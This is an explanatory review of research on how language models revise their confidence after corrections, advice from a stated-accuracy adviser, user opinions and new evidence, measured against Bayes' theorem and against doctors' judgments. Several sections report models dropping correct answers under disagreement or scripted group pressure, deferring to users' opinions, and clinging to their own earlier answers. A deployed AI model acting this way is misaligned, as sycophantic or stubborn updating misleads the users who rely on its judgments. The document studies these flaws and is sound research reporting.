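Ding blocked attention between parts of the text to find out which happens. Blocking attention from the answer to the correction increased the pull in all nine models, as expected if the models were using the correction. The table shows how much of the pull remained after two other blocks. A negative figure means the pull changed direction.

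| Model | Pull in nats (odds factor) | Pull left when the answer can't attend to the old statement | Pull left when no later text can attend to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 (9.6) | 208% | −3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 (8.8) | 134% | −6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 (6.6) | 48% | −20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 (6.0) | 164% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 (5.2) | 110% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 (4.8) | 112% | 16% |
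| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 (3.9) | 16% | 113% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 (1.8) | −302% | 290% |

In five of these models, hiding the old statement from the answer did not weaken the pull, but hiding it from all later text removed most or all of it. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through later text. In Qwen3-8B-Base, hiding the old statement from the answer even doubled the pull, so access to both statements seems to have helped this model discount the old one.

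Ding concludes that the other three models read the old statement directly. That fits Llama-3.1-70B, where the first block halved the pull. Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain, because hiding the statement from the answer alone removed most of the pull, yet the pull remained when the statement was hidden from all later text, including the answer. The percentages for Qwen2.5-32B look extreme mainly because its pull was small to begin with.

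Another result went against Ding's prediction. Ding replaced the old statement's internal states with ones computed when the label "Mistake:" came before the statement. In the eight models in the table, 72% to 108% of the pull remained, so the pull can't come only from the model having processed the statement before any sign of the error. In the experiments on misread sentences, by contrast, replacing the states of "the deer" removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models.

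### From two sentences to a conversation

Ding's test is closer to a premise correction than to a challenge, because it corrects a statement in the text rather than the model's answer. But the model never draws a conclusion from that statement. It only has to repeat the current value, which the correction supplies. Ding also tested only open models that are old by late 2026 standards, and seven of the nine had been trained only to continue text, not to answer users.

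In a longer conversation, the old value can influence the answer through more of the text. After the programmer withdraws the log line, the conversation still contains the model's diagnosis, its reasons for it, and perhaps several suggestions for finding the leak. The model wrote all of these while the log line was in its context, and the correction mentions none of them. Ding points out that adding a correction works less well than removing the corrected text, but removing only the log line would leave the diagnosis in the conversation.

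The influence may also fade as the conversation moves on. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined 47 cases in which a model had adopted a false claim under pressure. When the question was repeated immediately after a correction, the model answered correctly in 24 cases, or in 29 with a different wording. After five more exchanges, the figures rose to 33 and 37, close to the 39 correct answers in a fresh conversation. These corrections concerned the model's answer rather than a premise behind it, and a wrong answer did not always mean the model still accepted the false claim.

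This delay came after the correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the delay before them is longer, and the BeliefTrack puzzles gave a similar result. These results suggest that a user should correct a premise as early as possible, although none of the studies tracked confidence in a conclusion.

A leftover pull would matter more for an uncertain diagnosis than for the day of a meeting. In the programmer's case, the log line raised the odds of a leak by a factor of 5.4, or 1.7 nats. The smallest pull among Ding's eight models was 0.56 nats. If that much remained after the correction, the probability of a leak would fall only to 54% instead of returning to 40%, and if all 1.7 nats remained, it would not fall at all.

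Researchers could test this with a control like Ding's. In one conversation, the programmer would say the log line came from the service, then correct this after the model's diagnosis. In the other, the programmer would say from the start that the line came from another machine. Any difference in the model's final confidence in a leak would be due to its earlier reliance on the line.

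## The Google DeepMind experiment on advice and change of mind

After a premise is corrected, the model's earlier answer is still in the conversation, and its presence may make the model more confident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) by running the same questions with the earlier answer visible and with it removed. They also compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. Their experiment tests advice about an answer, not the correction of a premise.

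### Two turns and an invented adviser

Each question asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, got about 75% right. After it picked an option, it received a second message saying that another language model, trained on the same data and with a stated accuracy, had also answered the question. Gemma then gave a final answer.

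Kumaran and colleagues used a fictional adviser and varied its stated accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The adviser agreed with the model's first answer, picked the other option, or gave no answer, in which case the message showed "xx". The researchers also either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting combinations.

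A language model doesn't remember an earlier run unless the text it receives includes it. Kumaran and colleagues could therefore record the model's answer and its confidence, delete the answer, and run the model again, which wouldn't work with people because they remember what they said. The runs that also hid the adviser's answer were the baseline, because they gave the model no new information.

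### Calculating the ideal change

Kumaran and colleagues read confidence from the scores that the model gave to "a" and "b" as the next token after "My answer is:". The usual formula for turning such scores into probabilities made the model look too sure, so they first divided each score by a constant T, called the temperature:

confidence in a = e^(score of a / T) / (e^(score of a / T) + e^(score of b / T))

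Kumaran and colleagues set T to 3.3, which gave the lowest calibration error on 40,000 separate questions. If "a" scores five points more than "b", the model's confidence in "a" is 99% without this step and 82% with it. The remaining ECE was 0.09, so the readings were usable but not exact. They then tracked the model's confidence in its first answer through both turns, even if it finally chose the other option.

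For an adviser who disagrees, Bayes' theorem gives:

new confidence = prior × (1 − accuracy) / (prior × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − prior) × accuracy)

Suppose the model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other. The adviser had a 30% chance of picking that option if the model is right, and a 70% chance if the model is wrong. Multiplying these by the model's prior probabilities of being right and wrong gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the new confidence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The model should keep its answer but be 17 points less confident in it. If the adviser agrees instead, the products are 0.56 and 0.06, and confidence should rise to 90%.

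With two options, then, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

The formula assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on easy and hard questions, and that its mistakes are independent of the model's. According to the message, both had learned from the same data, which makes shared mistakes likely. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

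### What seeing its own answer did

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible, it switched only when the adviser disagreed, and then in 39.2% of cases. With the answer hidden, it switched in 85.0% of cases when the adviser disagreed, and the averages imply that it also switched in about 12% of baseline cases, where it received no advice. The model's answers are partly random, so some will differ between runs.

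Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favor an option more once they have chosen it. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 21 points on average. The answer was a single letter based on knowledge the model still had, so seeing it should have added almost nothing to the model's confidence.

The table shows how far the average final confidence was above or below the Bayesian figure, in percentage points. It includes the larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 500 questions per combination.

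| Advice | Model's first answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | Shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Agrees | Shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

In the baseline, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence was almost exactly what it should have been, so the second message alone did not shift it. GPT-4o's average confidence was already 15 points too low in the baseline, so the advice may not have caused up to half of its 31-point shortfall after disagreement.

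### Too much weight on disagreement

When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem prescribes after the adviser disagreed, and 1.095 times as far after the adviser agreed. In the worked example, disagreement should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would lower it to 37%, so the model would switch answers when it should have kept its first one. Agreement would raise its confidence to 91% instead of 90%.

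The figure of 2.58 is an average of ratios that depend heavily on the adviser's stated accuracy. If a perfect adviser disagrees, confidence should fall to zero, and it can't go lower. The excess must therefore come from less accurate advisers. For an adviser who is right half the time, the ideal change is zero, so the ratio can't be calculated.

Confidence also has less room to rise than to fall, which limits the ratio for agreement. In the worked example, the fall to 37% divided the model's odds by 6.9. Multiplying them by 6.9 after agreement would have raised its confidence to 97%, for a ratio of 1.6. The observed ratio of 1.095 is well below that, so the limited room to rise probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

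For a closer look at disagreement with the answer hidden, Kumaran and colleagues ran 10,000 questions at each level of accuracy. They found the starting confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the model should start to switch | Confidence at which it switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

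When an adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, the model treated it as if it were right 77% of the time. The invitation to change the answer can't alone explain this result, because the baseline message contained the same invitation and the model still switched steadily less often as its confidence rose.

Below the confidence threshold the model nearly always switched its answer, and above it the rate of switching fell sharply, a pattern Kumaran and colleagues describe as a cliff. An ideal reasoner would always switch on one side of the threshold and never on the other, so the sharp drop isn't a fault in itself. The model's mistake was to put the threshold too high. The drop is also more gradual than "cliff" suggests, since on the fitted curves the rate takes 24 to 37 points of confidence to fall from 90% of its maximum to 10%. Even so, a modest difference in starting confidence could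 determine whether a user sees a firm answer or a complete reversal.

### Stubborn and too easily moved

Seeing its own answer makes the model too confident, while disagreement lowers its confidence too much. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer and found that disagreement still lowered Gemma 3 12B's confidence twice as much as it should have.

In the worked example, seeing its own first answer would add 21 points to the model's 80% confidence, and disagreeing advice would subtract 34, twice the ideal 17. The model would end at 67%, close to the correct 63%, and keep its answer. If its first answer were hidden, the same advice would lower its confidence to 37%. If it saw its first answer but got no advice, it would be nearly certain. These figures are rough because they apply averages to a single case, but they show how one model can look stubborn, reasonable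 or easily led on the same question.

Gemma 3 27B's result was misleadingly good when it could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed. It was less than one point from the ideal, but the rest of its column shows that two large errors had canceled out. In GPT-4o, disagreement was the stronger influence. Even when the model could see its own answer, it switched in 83.8% of cases after disagreement, compared with only 0.7% with no advice.

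Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction to disagreement may come from training on human ratings, which could make models too deferential to criticism. They did not test this explanation. If deference were the only cause, the models should also have overreacted to agreement, but they hardly did.

The same influences appeared outside geography. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's responses to four-option trivia questions. The inputs were Gemma's starting confidence, the advice, and whether its first answer was visible. The statistical model then closely predicted Gemma's responses to school mathematics problems.

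### Whether the model was only copying

A model that repeats its first answer without rereading the question would also look stubborn. To test for this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own answer in 8.8%, so it was checking the answer against the question. But checking whether a number is even is much easier than checking a latitude, and the model may rely more on its earlier answer when it can't verify it.

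Another possibility was that the model relies more on text in the conversation than on knowledge from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were as visible as the first answer. The model still changed its answer in only 17.2% of cases when its first answer was shown, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the last control, the message attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared: the model switched 33.2% of the time when this answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model favors only its own answers, which they take as support for the idea that the bias comes from a drive to stay consistent with its earlier choice.

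OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also switched less when it could see its answer (18.1% against 42.6%). Its scores were unavailable, so there are no confidence figures for it. GPT-4o overweighted disagreement to a similar degree, at 2.44 times the ideal, and Gemma 3 27B did so even more, at 3.40 times. A small DeepSeek model instead switched more often after agreement than after disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues took this as a failure to follow the advice and did not analyze it further.

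### Tests on newer models

These models are old by late 2026 standards. Newer studies repeat parts of the experiment, but they don't state an adviser's accuracy, so they can't be used to calculate the ratio of a model's change in confidence to the Bayesian change.

GPT-5.2 shows extra confidence in its own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. GPT-5.2 was 11 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as its own, and six open models were 18 points more confident on average.

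Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each option in turn as the model's own answer, including options it would not have chosen. The probabilities the model gave the four options should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the model expressed its confidence. When they came from the user, it was between 135% and 243%. The practical advice is to present an answer as the user's before asking a model to rate it, which reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

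Discussing an answer for longer does not always make a model more confident in it. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) had three models elaborate on their own answers without receiving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 3.2 points less confident on average, while the confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed by less than one point. The study used only 15 questions per model, so small effects in either direction could be chance.

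*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) reports the closest test of hiding the answer. Ni and Zou asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" They kept only the questions a model answered correctly, then had three scripted participants all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted that answer.

| Model | Own answer shown | Own answer hidden |
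|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

Three of the four models were less likely to change their earlier answer when they could see it, though the size of the effect varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of the four, was more likely to change its answer. Its prompt had a different format, which may have contributed to the reversal.

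Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity when they switched to a wrong answer. With the earlier answer hidden, all four models still represented the correct intermediate fact, such as "Spain", while stating the wrong capital. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed everything the answer was based on. But this activity doesn't show that the model still believed the correct answer, since it may just result from reading the question.

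### A bare correction and an argument

A visible answer also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), by a different researcher named Ni, tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with exam questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. After recording a first answer, Ni asked the question again with a note saying that another participant had chosen a particular option. Some notes included an argument for that option.

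The note followed either the question alone or the question and a replay of the first response. Ni presented the replay either as the model's own turn or as another participant's solution.

| What came before the note | Right answers lost (no note / wrong note / wrong note with false argument) | Wrong answers fixed (no note / correct note / correct note with true argument) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.2% / 27.6% / 40.2% | 21.4% / 80.2% / 95.0% |
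| Own reasoning and answer | 2.1% / 1.9% / 20.5% | 8.5% / 23.3% / 71.4% |
| Same text, credited to another participant | 0.0% / 1.0% / 16.1% | 15.7% / 44.8% / 80.0% |
| Own answer without the reasoning | 3.7% / 8.4% / 30.9% | 29.6% / 43.9% / 89.7% |

Given a correct note with no argument, the model corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when it saw only the question, but 23.3% when its own reasoning came first. Replaying the reasoning also made the model less likely to correct itself without a note, which explains part of the gap. After allowing for that, Ni found that the replay reduced the note's effect by 40 percentage points, with a plausible range of 15 to 64. With the replay, adding a true argument to the note raised the share corrected to 71.4%.

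These figures don't show whether the model updated too little. A bare claim from an unknown participant is weak evidence, so accepting it 80% of the time may be too often, and 23% may be closer to right. The true argument is a better test because the model can check it. There, the replay made little difference beyond its effect on unprompted corrections, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

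The replayed text helped the model keep right answers about equally well whether Ni credited it to the model or to someone else. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' control, in which the bias vanished when the answer came from another model. But Kumaran and colleagues showed their model only a letter from a source of unknown accuracy, while Ni showed a worked solution. A good solution deserves some weight whoever wrote it, so part of the effect in Ni's experiment may be reasonable.

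In a separate experiment, Ni moved the note around the prompt, using questions that the model otherwise answered wrongly less than 1% of the time. A bare wrong claim raised the error rate most when it came just before the model's answer, to 21.7%, compared with 10.9% in the system prompt. With a false argument, the error rate was 67.2% when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. As long as the note came before the question, it mattered much less whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

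Crediting the note to a professor or the session's organizer raised the error rate by roughly 10 points when the note made a bare claim and 25 when it included an argument. A confident tone had a similar effect. These results come from a single model, and Ni recorded its answers but not its confidence.

### Advice about an answer and correction of a premise

The adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment gives evidence for a rival answer, so its disagreement is a rebutting correction. The programmer who withdraws the log line undercuts the memory leak diagnosis without favoring any particular rival. We therefore can't use the factor of 2.58 to predict how far a model's confidence in that diagnosis will fall.

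The programmer is also a person, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' adviser was another language model. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions together with answers that others had supposedly given. When nine human experts all gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them in 36.5% of cases, compared with 16.0% when that answer came from nine language models. Friends had about as much influence as other models. A user might therefore influence a model more or less than the adviser did, depending on how much expertise the model assumes the user has.

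The effect of a visible answer is more likely to apply to the memory leak diagnosis. If seeing that diagnosis raised the model's confidence by 21 percentage points, as in Gemma 3 12B, the model would be about 61% confident after the correction instead of 40%. Researchers could check this by replacing the diagnosis with "xx" before sending the correction.

Ni and Zou come closest to testing a premise. In one version of their experiment, the scripted participants said that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy before giving Rome as the answer. With the models' own answers visible, this persuaded Gemma 4 E4B in 52% of cases, compared with 25% for the wrong answer alone, and Qwen3.6-27B in 49%, compared with 39%. Adding the premise made no difference to Qwen3.5-4B. When the participants correctly placed the building in Spain but named the wrong Spanish capital, only Gemma was persuaded more than 8%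 of the time. A wrong answer can therefore be more persuasive with a false premise than alone, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the premise because the participants always gave the wrong answer too.

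## The size of models' updates compared with Bayes' theorem and with doctors' judgments

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate an ideal change in confidence because they told the model how accurate its adviser was. Evidence in ordinary conversation rarely comes with such a figure. When the programmer pastes in a log line, for example, the model isn't told how often services with a memory leak produce that line. Researchers can instead ask the model how strong it thinks the evidence is, then check whether its confidence changes by a matching amount.

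### Checking an update against the model's own estimates

The check uses four questions, each asked in a separate conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. In the programmer's case, a researcher would ask the model how probable a memory leak is before anyone has read a log, how probable the out-of-memory line is if the service leaks memory, how probable the line is if it doesn't, and how probable a leak is once the line has appeared. The researcher would then use Bayes' theorem to calculate a posterior from the first three answers and compare it with the fourth.

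Suppose the model puts the probability of a leak at 40% before learning of the line and 65% afterward. It also puts the probability of the line at 90% if there is a leak and 16.7% if there isn't, which makes the line 5.4 times as probable with a leak. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a leak should therefore rise from 0.67 to 3.6, a probability of 78%. The model's 65% corresponds to odds of only 1.86, so it has updated too little.

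Researchers usually measure the shortfall in log odds, because evidence that multiplies the odds by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the log odds. The line should have raised the log odds by log(5.4) = 1.69, but the model raised them by log(1.86 / 0.67) = 1.02, or 61% of the required update. An answer of 90%, as in the opening example, would have raised them by 2.60, about one and a half times the required update.

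This method doesn't require anyone to know whether the service leaks memory, so it also works for questions without an agreed answer. But it tests only whether the model's figures are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly gave the line the same probability with and without a leak, and so stayed at 40%, would pass.

### Small updates in base models

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) applied this check to base models, which are trained only to continue text. They had GPT-4o write test material in ten categories, such as novelists, with at least five candidates and 20 pieces of evidence in each.

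In one example, the model reads "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. Leaving out the first sentence gives the priors. Putting the author first and recording the probability of "social observers" after each name gives the likelihoods. For each pair of candidates, c1 and c2, and each piece of evidence, x, they then compare two quantities:

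expected update = log(P(x | c1) / P(x | c2))

observed update = log(P(c1 | x) / P(c2 | x)) − log(P(c1) / P(c2))

The expected update is how far the evidence should shift the odds between the two authors, and the observed update is how far it did shift them. The Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations. A BCC of 0 means they have no linear relation.

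The BCC is a correlation, so it doesn't measure the size of updates. A model that always moved a third of the required distance would have a perfect BCC of 1. Imran and colleagues didn't score the error directly because a model that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero, and therefore no error. To measure size, they report the slope of the best-fit line for observed updates against expected ones, which should be 1.

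The table shows the smaller and larger model that they list for each family.

| Family (billions of parameters) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 / 1.6) | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 | 64.4% / 67.9% |
| Pythia (0.2 / 12.0) | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 | 63.7% / 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 (1.7 / 10.3) | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 | 70.4% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3 (1.2 / 8.0) | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 | 73.8% / 74.7% |
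| Qwen 2.5 (3.1 / 14.8) | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 74.3% / 75.8% |

Across all the models, the BCC correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.906. Coherence therefore rose steadily with size, but the correlation doesn't measure how coherent the models were. Even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

Every model's gradient was below 1, which Imran and colleagues interpret as under-updating. They could not explain it, but found that the gradient was lowest for the least probable evidence. Measurement noise may be part of the explanation. The probability of a long sentence depends on its exact wording as well as its meaning, so the measured likelihoods contain variation that has little to do with the author. This noise lowers the gradient even if the updates are right. If only the likelihoods were noisy, a perfect updater would have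 a gradient equal to its BCC squared. For the largest Qwen model that would be 0.55, not far above the observed 0.48. The models may therefore under-update much less than their gradients suggest.

### An exponent for the final probabilities

Chat models can end up too certain instead. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, used 4,975 problems from four reasoning benchmarks. They had chat models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, give a probability for each possible answer before and after seeing evidence, such as a checker's verdict or retrieved text. They converted the evidence into a weight for each answer and fitted this relationship:

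new probability ∝ (old probability × evidence weight)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. If the exponent α is 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem with the evidence weights as likelihoods. A larger exponent makes the final probabilities more extreme, and a smaller one makes them more even.

The estimated exponent was 1.163, with a margin of 0.084. In the log example, the prior and the line together give odds of 3.6 to 1 for a leak. Raising 3.6 to the power of 1.163 gives 4.4, so the model would end at 82% instead of 78%. It would over-update slightly, but end far below the 90% in the opening example.

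But an exponent above 1 doesn't always mean that the model moved too far. The exponent applies to the prior as well as the evidence, so it measures excess certainty in whichever answer comes out ahead. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer and new evidence should halve the odds, from 4 to 2, lowering its confidence to 67%. With the exponent, the odds become 2.24 and its confidence falls only to 69%, so the model updates too little. If the evidence favored neither answer, the model's confidence should stay at 80% but would rise to 83%.

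The exponent also depends on how the researchers scored the evidence. If they weighted the evidence too weakly, a model that responded correctly would seem to exaggerate it. The exponent was 1.03 with the baseline prompt and 1.26 when they scaled the evidence aggressively, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.21. Farmer and colleagues therefore treat the exponent as a description of a particular setup, not a fixed property of a model.

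### Updates when the user has an opinion

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, which complicates the comparison. *BASIL* handles this by asking for the posterior with three different prompts. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds a named third person's belief that the outcome will occur, and the third has the user state that belief instead. If an opinion matters only for the information it carries, the last two prompts should have about the same effect, unless the user is in a better position to know.

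Models answered three kinds of questions without certain answers: how a partial conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether behavior would be acceptable in a particular country. In GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the log odds of the outcome by 0.40, which would take a probability from 50% to 60%. A third person's opinion raised them nearly as much, by 0.32. In Llama 3.2 3B, the user's opinion raised the log odds by 0.55, while the third person's had almost no effect. GPT-4o-mini's response could be ordinary, though perhaps excessive, trust in what people say. Llama's is harder to defend, since the prompt gave no reason to think that the user knew more than the other person.

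Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the models, shifted least, by 0.15. That would take 50% only to 54%.

*BASIL* also compares each posterior with the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. The typical gap was large even when no one's opinion was given, from about 20 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini to 45 in Mistral 7B. These figures are root mean square errors, which give large gaps extra weight. Adding the user's opinion hardly changed the typical gap for most models, and GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly, from 19.7 to 18.4 points.

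The average combines two opposite effects. The opinion always favored the outcome, so it tended to raise the model's probability. When that probability was already above the Bayesian figure, raising it further necessarily increased the error. When it was below, the error usually shrank. The second effect shows that a low error isn't proof of good reasoning, because sycophancy can cancel out a tendency to update too little. The Bayesian figure ignores the opinion, so any weight the model gives the opinion counts as a departure from that figure, even if a sensible listener would give it some.

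In one of the paper's remedies, the researchers adjusted the models' priors to match how often outcomes actually occurred. This alone made the models less consistent, because their posteriors were still based on the old priors. Consistency improved when the researchers also multiplied each posterior's odds by the factor they had applied to its prior's odds.

### Updates that shrink during a game

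In a long exchange, a model may also respond less and less to new evidence. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games against opponents with hidden characteristics. In the simplest game, both players choose A or B in every round, and the model knows that its opponent is one of two types. Each type chooses A with a known probability, so Bayes' theorem gives the exact update without relying on the model's own likelihoods.

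Suppose the first type of opponent chooses A 80% of the time and the second type 40%. Each A then doubles the odds that the opponent is the first type. Starting from 50%, four in a row would raise the probability to 67%, then 80%, 89% and 94%. The steps get smaller in percentage points, but each adds the same 0.69 to the log odds. An observation in round 15 should therefore shift the log odds as much as the same observation in round 1.

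The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking for them directly and by training simple classifiers to predict the opponent's type from the hidden states. In Llama 3.1 70B, the classifiers' updates were about the right size at first, with a gradient of about 1, but the gradient later fell below 1. Update size also declined in other models and games. The BCC of the classifiers' readings fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the simple game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game.

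The updates may shrink because the models track what share of the opponent's choices were A, instead of adding up the evidence. A single choice changes that share a lot in round 2 but very little in round 15. Sobotka and colleagues did not test this explanation. For the programmer, shrinking updates would mean that a log line has less effect after an hour of troubleshooting than at the start. A correction might also have less effect by then, but the games include no corrections.

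### Why the results disagree

These studies, together with the experiment on advice, cover most of the possible results:

| Study | Models | What sets the strength of the evidence | How confidence was read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Base, up to 14.8 billion parameters | The model's own likelihoods | Token probabilities | Updates too small |
| Farmer and colleagues | Chat, including GPT-5.2 | Scores built by the researchers | Mainly stated probabilities | Final probabilities slightly too extreme |
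| *BASIL* | Chat, mostly small | The model's own likelihoods | Stated probabilities | Too large in some cases, too small in others |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Chat, 20 to 70 billion parameters | The rules of the game | Hidden states and stated beliefs | About right at first in Llama, then too small |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Chat, mostly small | The adviser's stated accuracy | Token probabilities | Too large after disagreement |

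Differences in training might explain the differing results, since the only study limited to base models found the most consistent under-updating. Chat training often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, which would raise the exponent. But Sobotka and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their experiments on base versions of their models, so chat training may affect how extreme the probabilities are without causing updates to shrink during a game.

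The source of the evidence probably matters more. In the novelist test, the evidence is a plain sentence, with no one arguing for an answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, it comes from an adviser, and Gemma 3 12B updated 2.58 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed but hardly overreacted when the adviser agreed. A single figure for how strongly a model updates would therefore be misleading.

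Measurements of the evidence's strength can also be wrong. Updates look too small when the likelihoods are noisy and too large when researchers underestimate the evidence. The games avoid both problems because their rules fix the likelihoods, so their early rounds are the best evidence here that a model can make updates of about the right size.

How researchers measure confidence changes the results, even with the same model and questions. When one version of the *BASIL* tests asked how many times out of ten the model would call a statement true, instead of asking for a percentage, GPT-4o-mini's typical gap from the Bayesian posterior rose from 20 to 42 points. The hidden-state classifiers in the games were usually more accurate than the models' stated beliefs, so a user may see a poor update even when the model contains better information.

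The number of rounds also matters, because the shrinking appears only over several rounds and the novelist test has a single update. Farmer and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.2, whose exponents were often lower in later rounds of evidence.

Finally, the studies use different scales: the factor of 2.58 compares changes in percentage points, while the gradients compare changes in log odds. If disagreement should lower a model's confidence from 80% to 63% but lowers it to 37%, the drop is about 2.5 times as large as it should be in percentage points and 2.2 times in log odds. These two ratios are close, but they differ more near 0% and 100%, where a change of a few points can be a large change in odds.

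### How doctors would update

Medical schools test the same skill with script concordance tests, which ask for ratings instead of probabilities. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds a new finding, and asks how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. The answer is usually on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely", with "no change" in the middle. For example, a doctor might suspect a blood clot in the lung of a patient with chest pain, then learn that one of the patient's legs is swollen. The swelling makes a clot in the lung more likely, because many of these clots come from the legs.

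A panel of experienced doctors provides the answer key. Usually, the panel's most common answer earns a full point and the others earn partial credit in proportion to how many doctors chose them. If six of ten doctors choose "somewhat more likely", three choose "no change" and one chooses "much more likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. Scores tend to rise with training. *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil* (Roberti, Roberti and colleagues, 2016) reports that, among 159 students tested, pre-clinical students averaged 51.6% and clinical students 63.4%.

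Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models such a test in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased. The comparison group was 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training.

The published version covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The earlier reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several question sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

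The models, particularly the reasoning models, chose the ends of the scale too often. About 30% of the questions contained a finding that should not have changed the diagnosis, and McCoy said in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) attributes part of the problem to changes meant to improve models' reasoning. However, o3, a reasoning model, had the highest score, so reasoning doesn't always make the result worse.

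The models' ratings could be too extreme even if their probabilities moved by the right amount. For example, a doctor might rate a rise from 40% to 60% as "somewhat more likely", while a model might rate the same rise as "much more likely". The ratings therefore don't necessarily contradict the small updates in base models, though they seem to.

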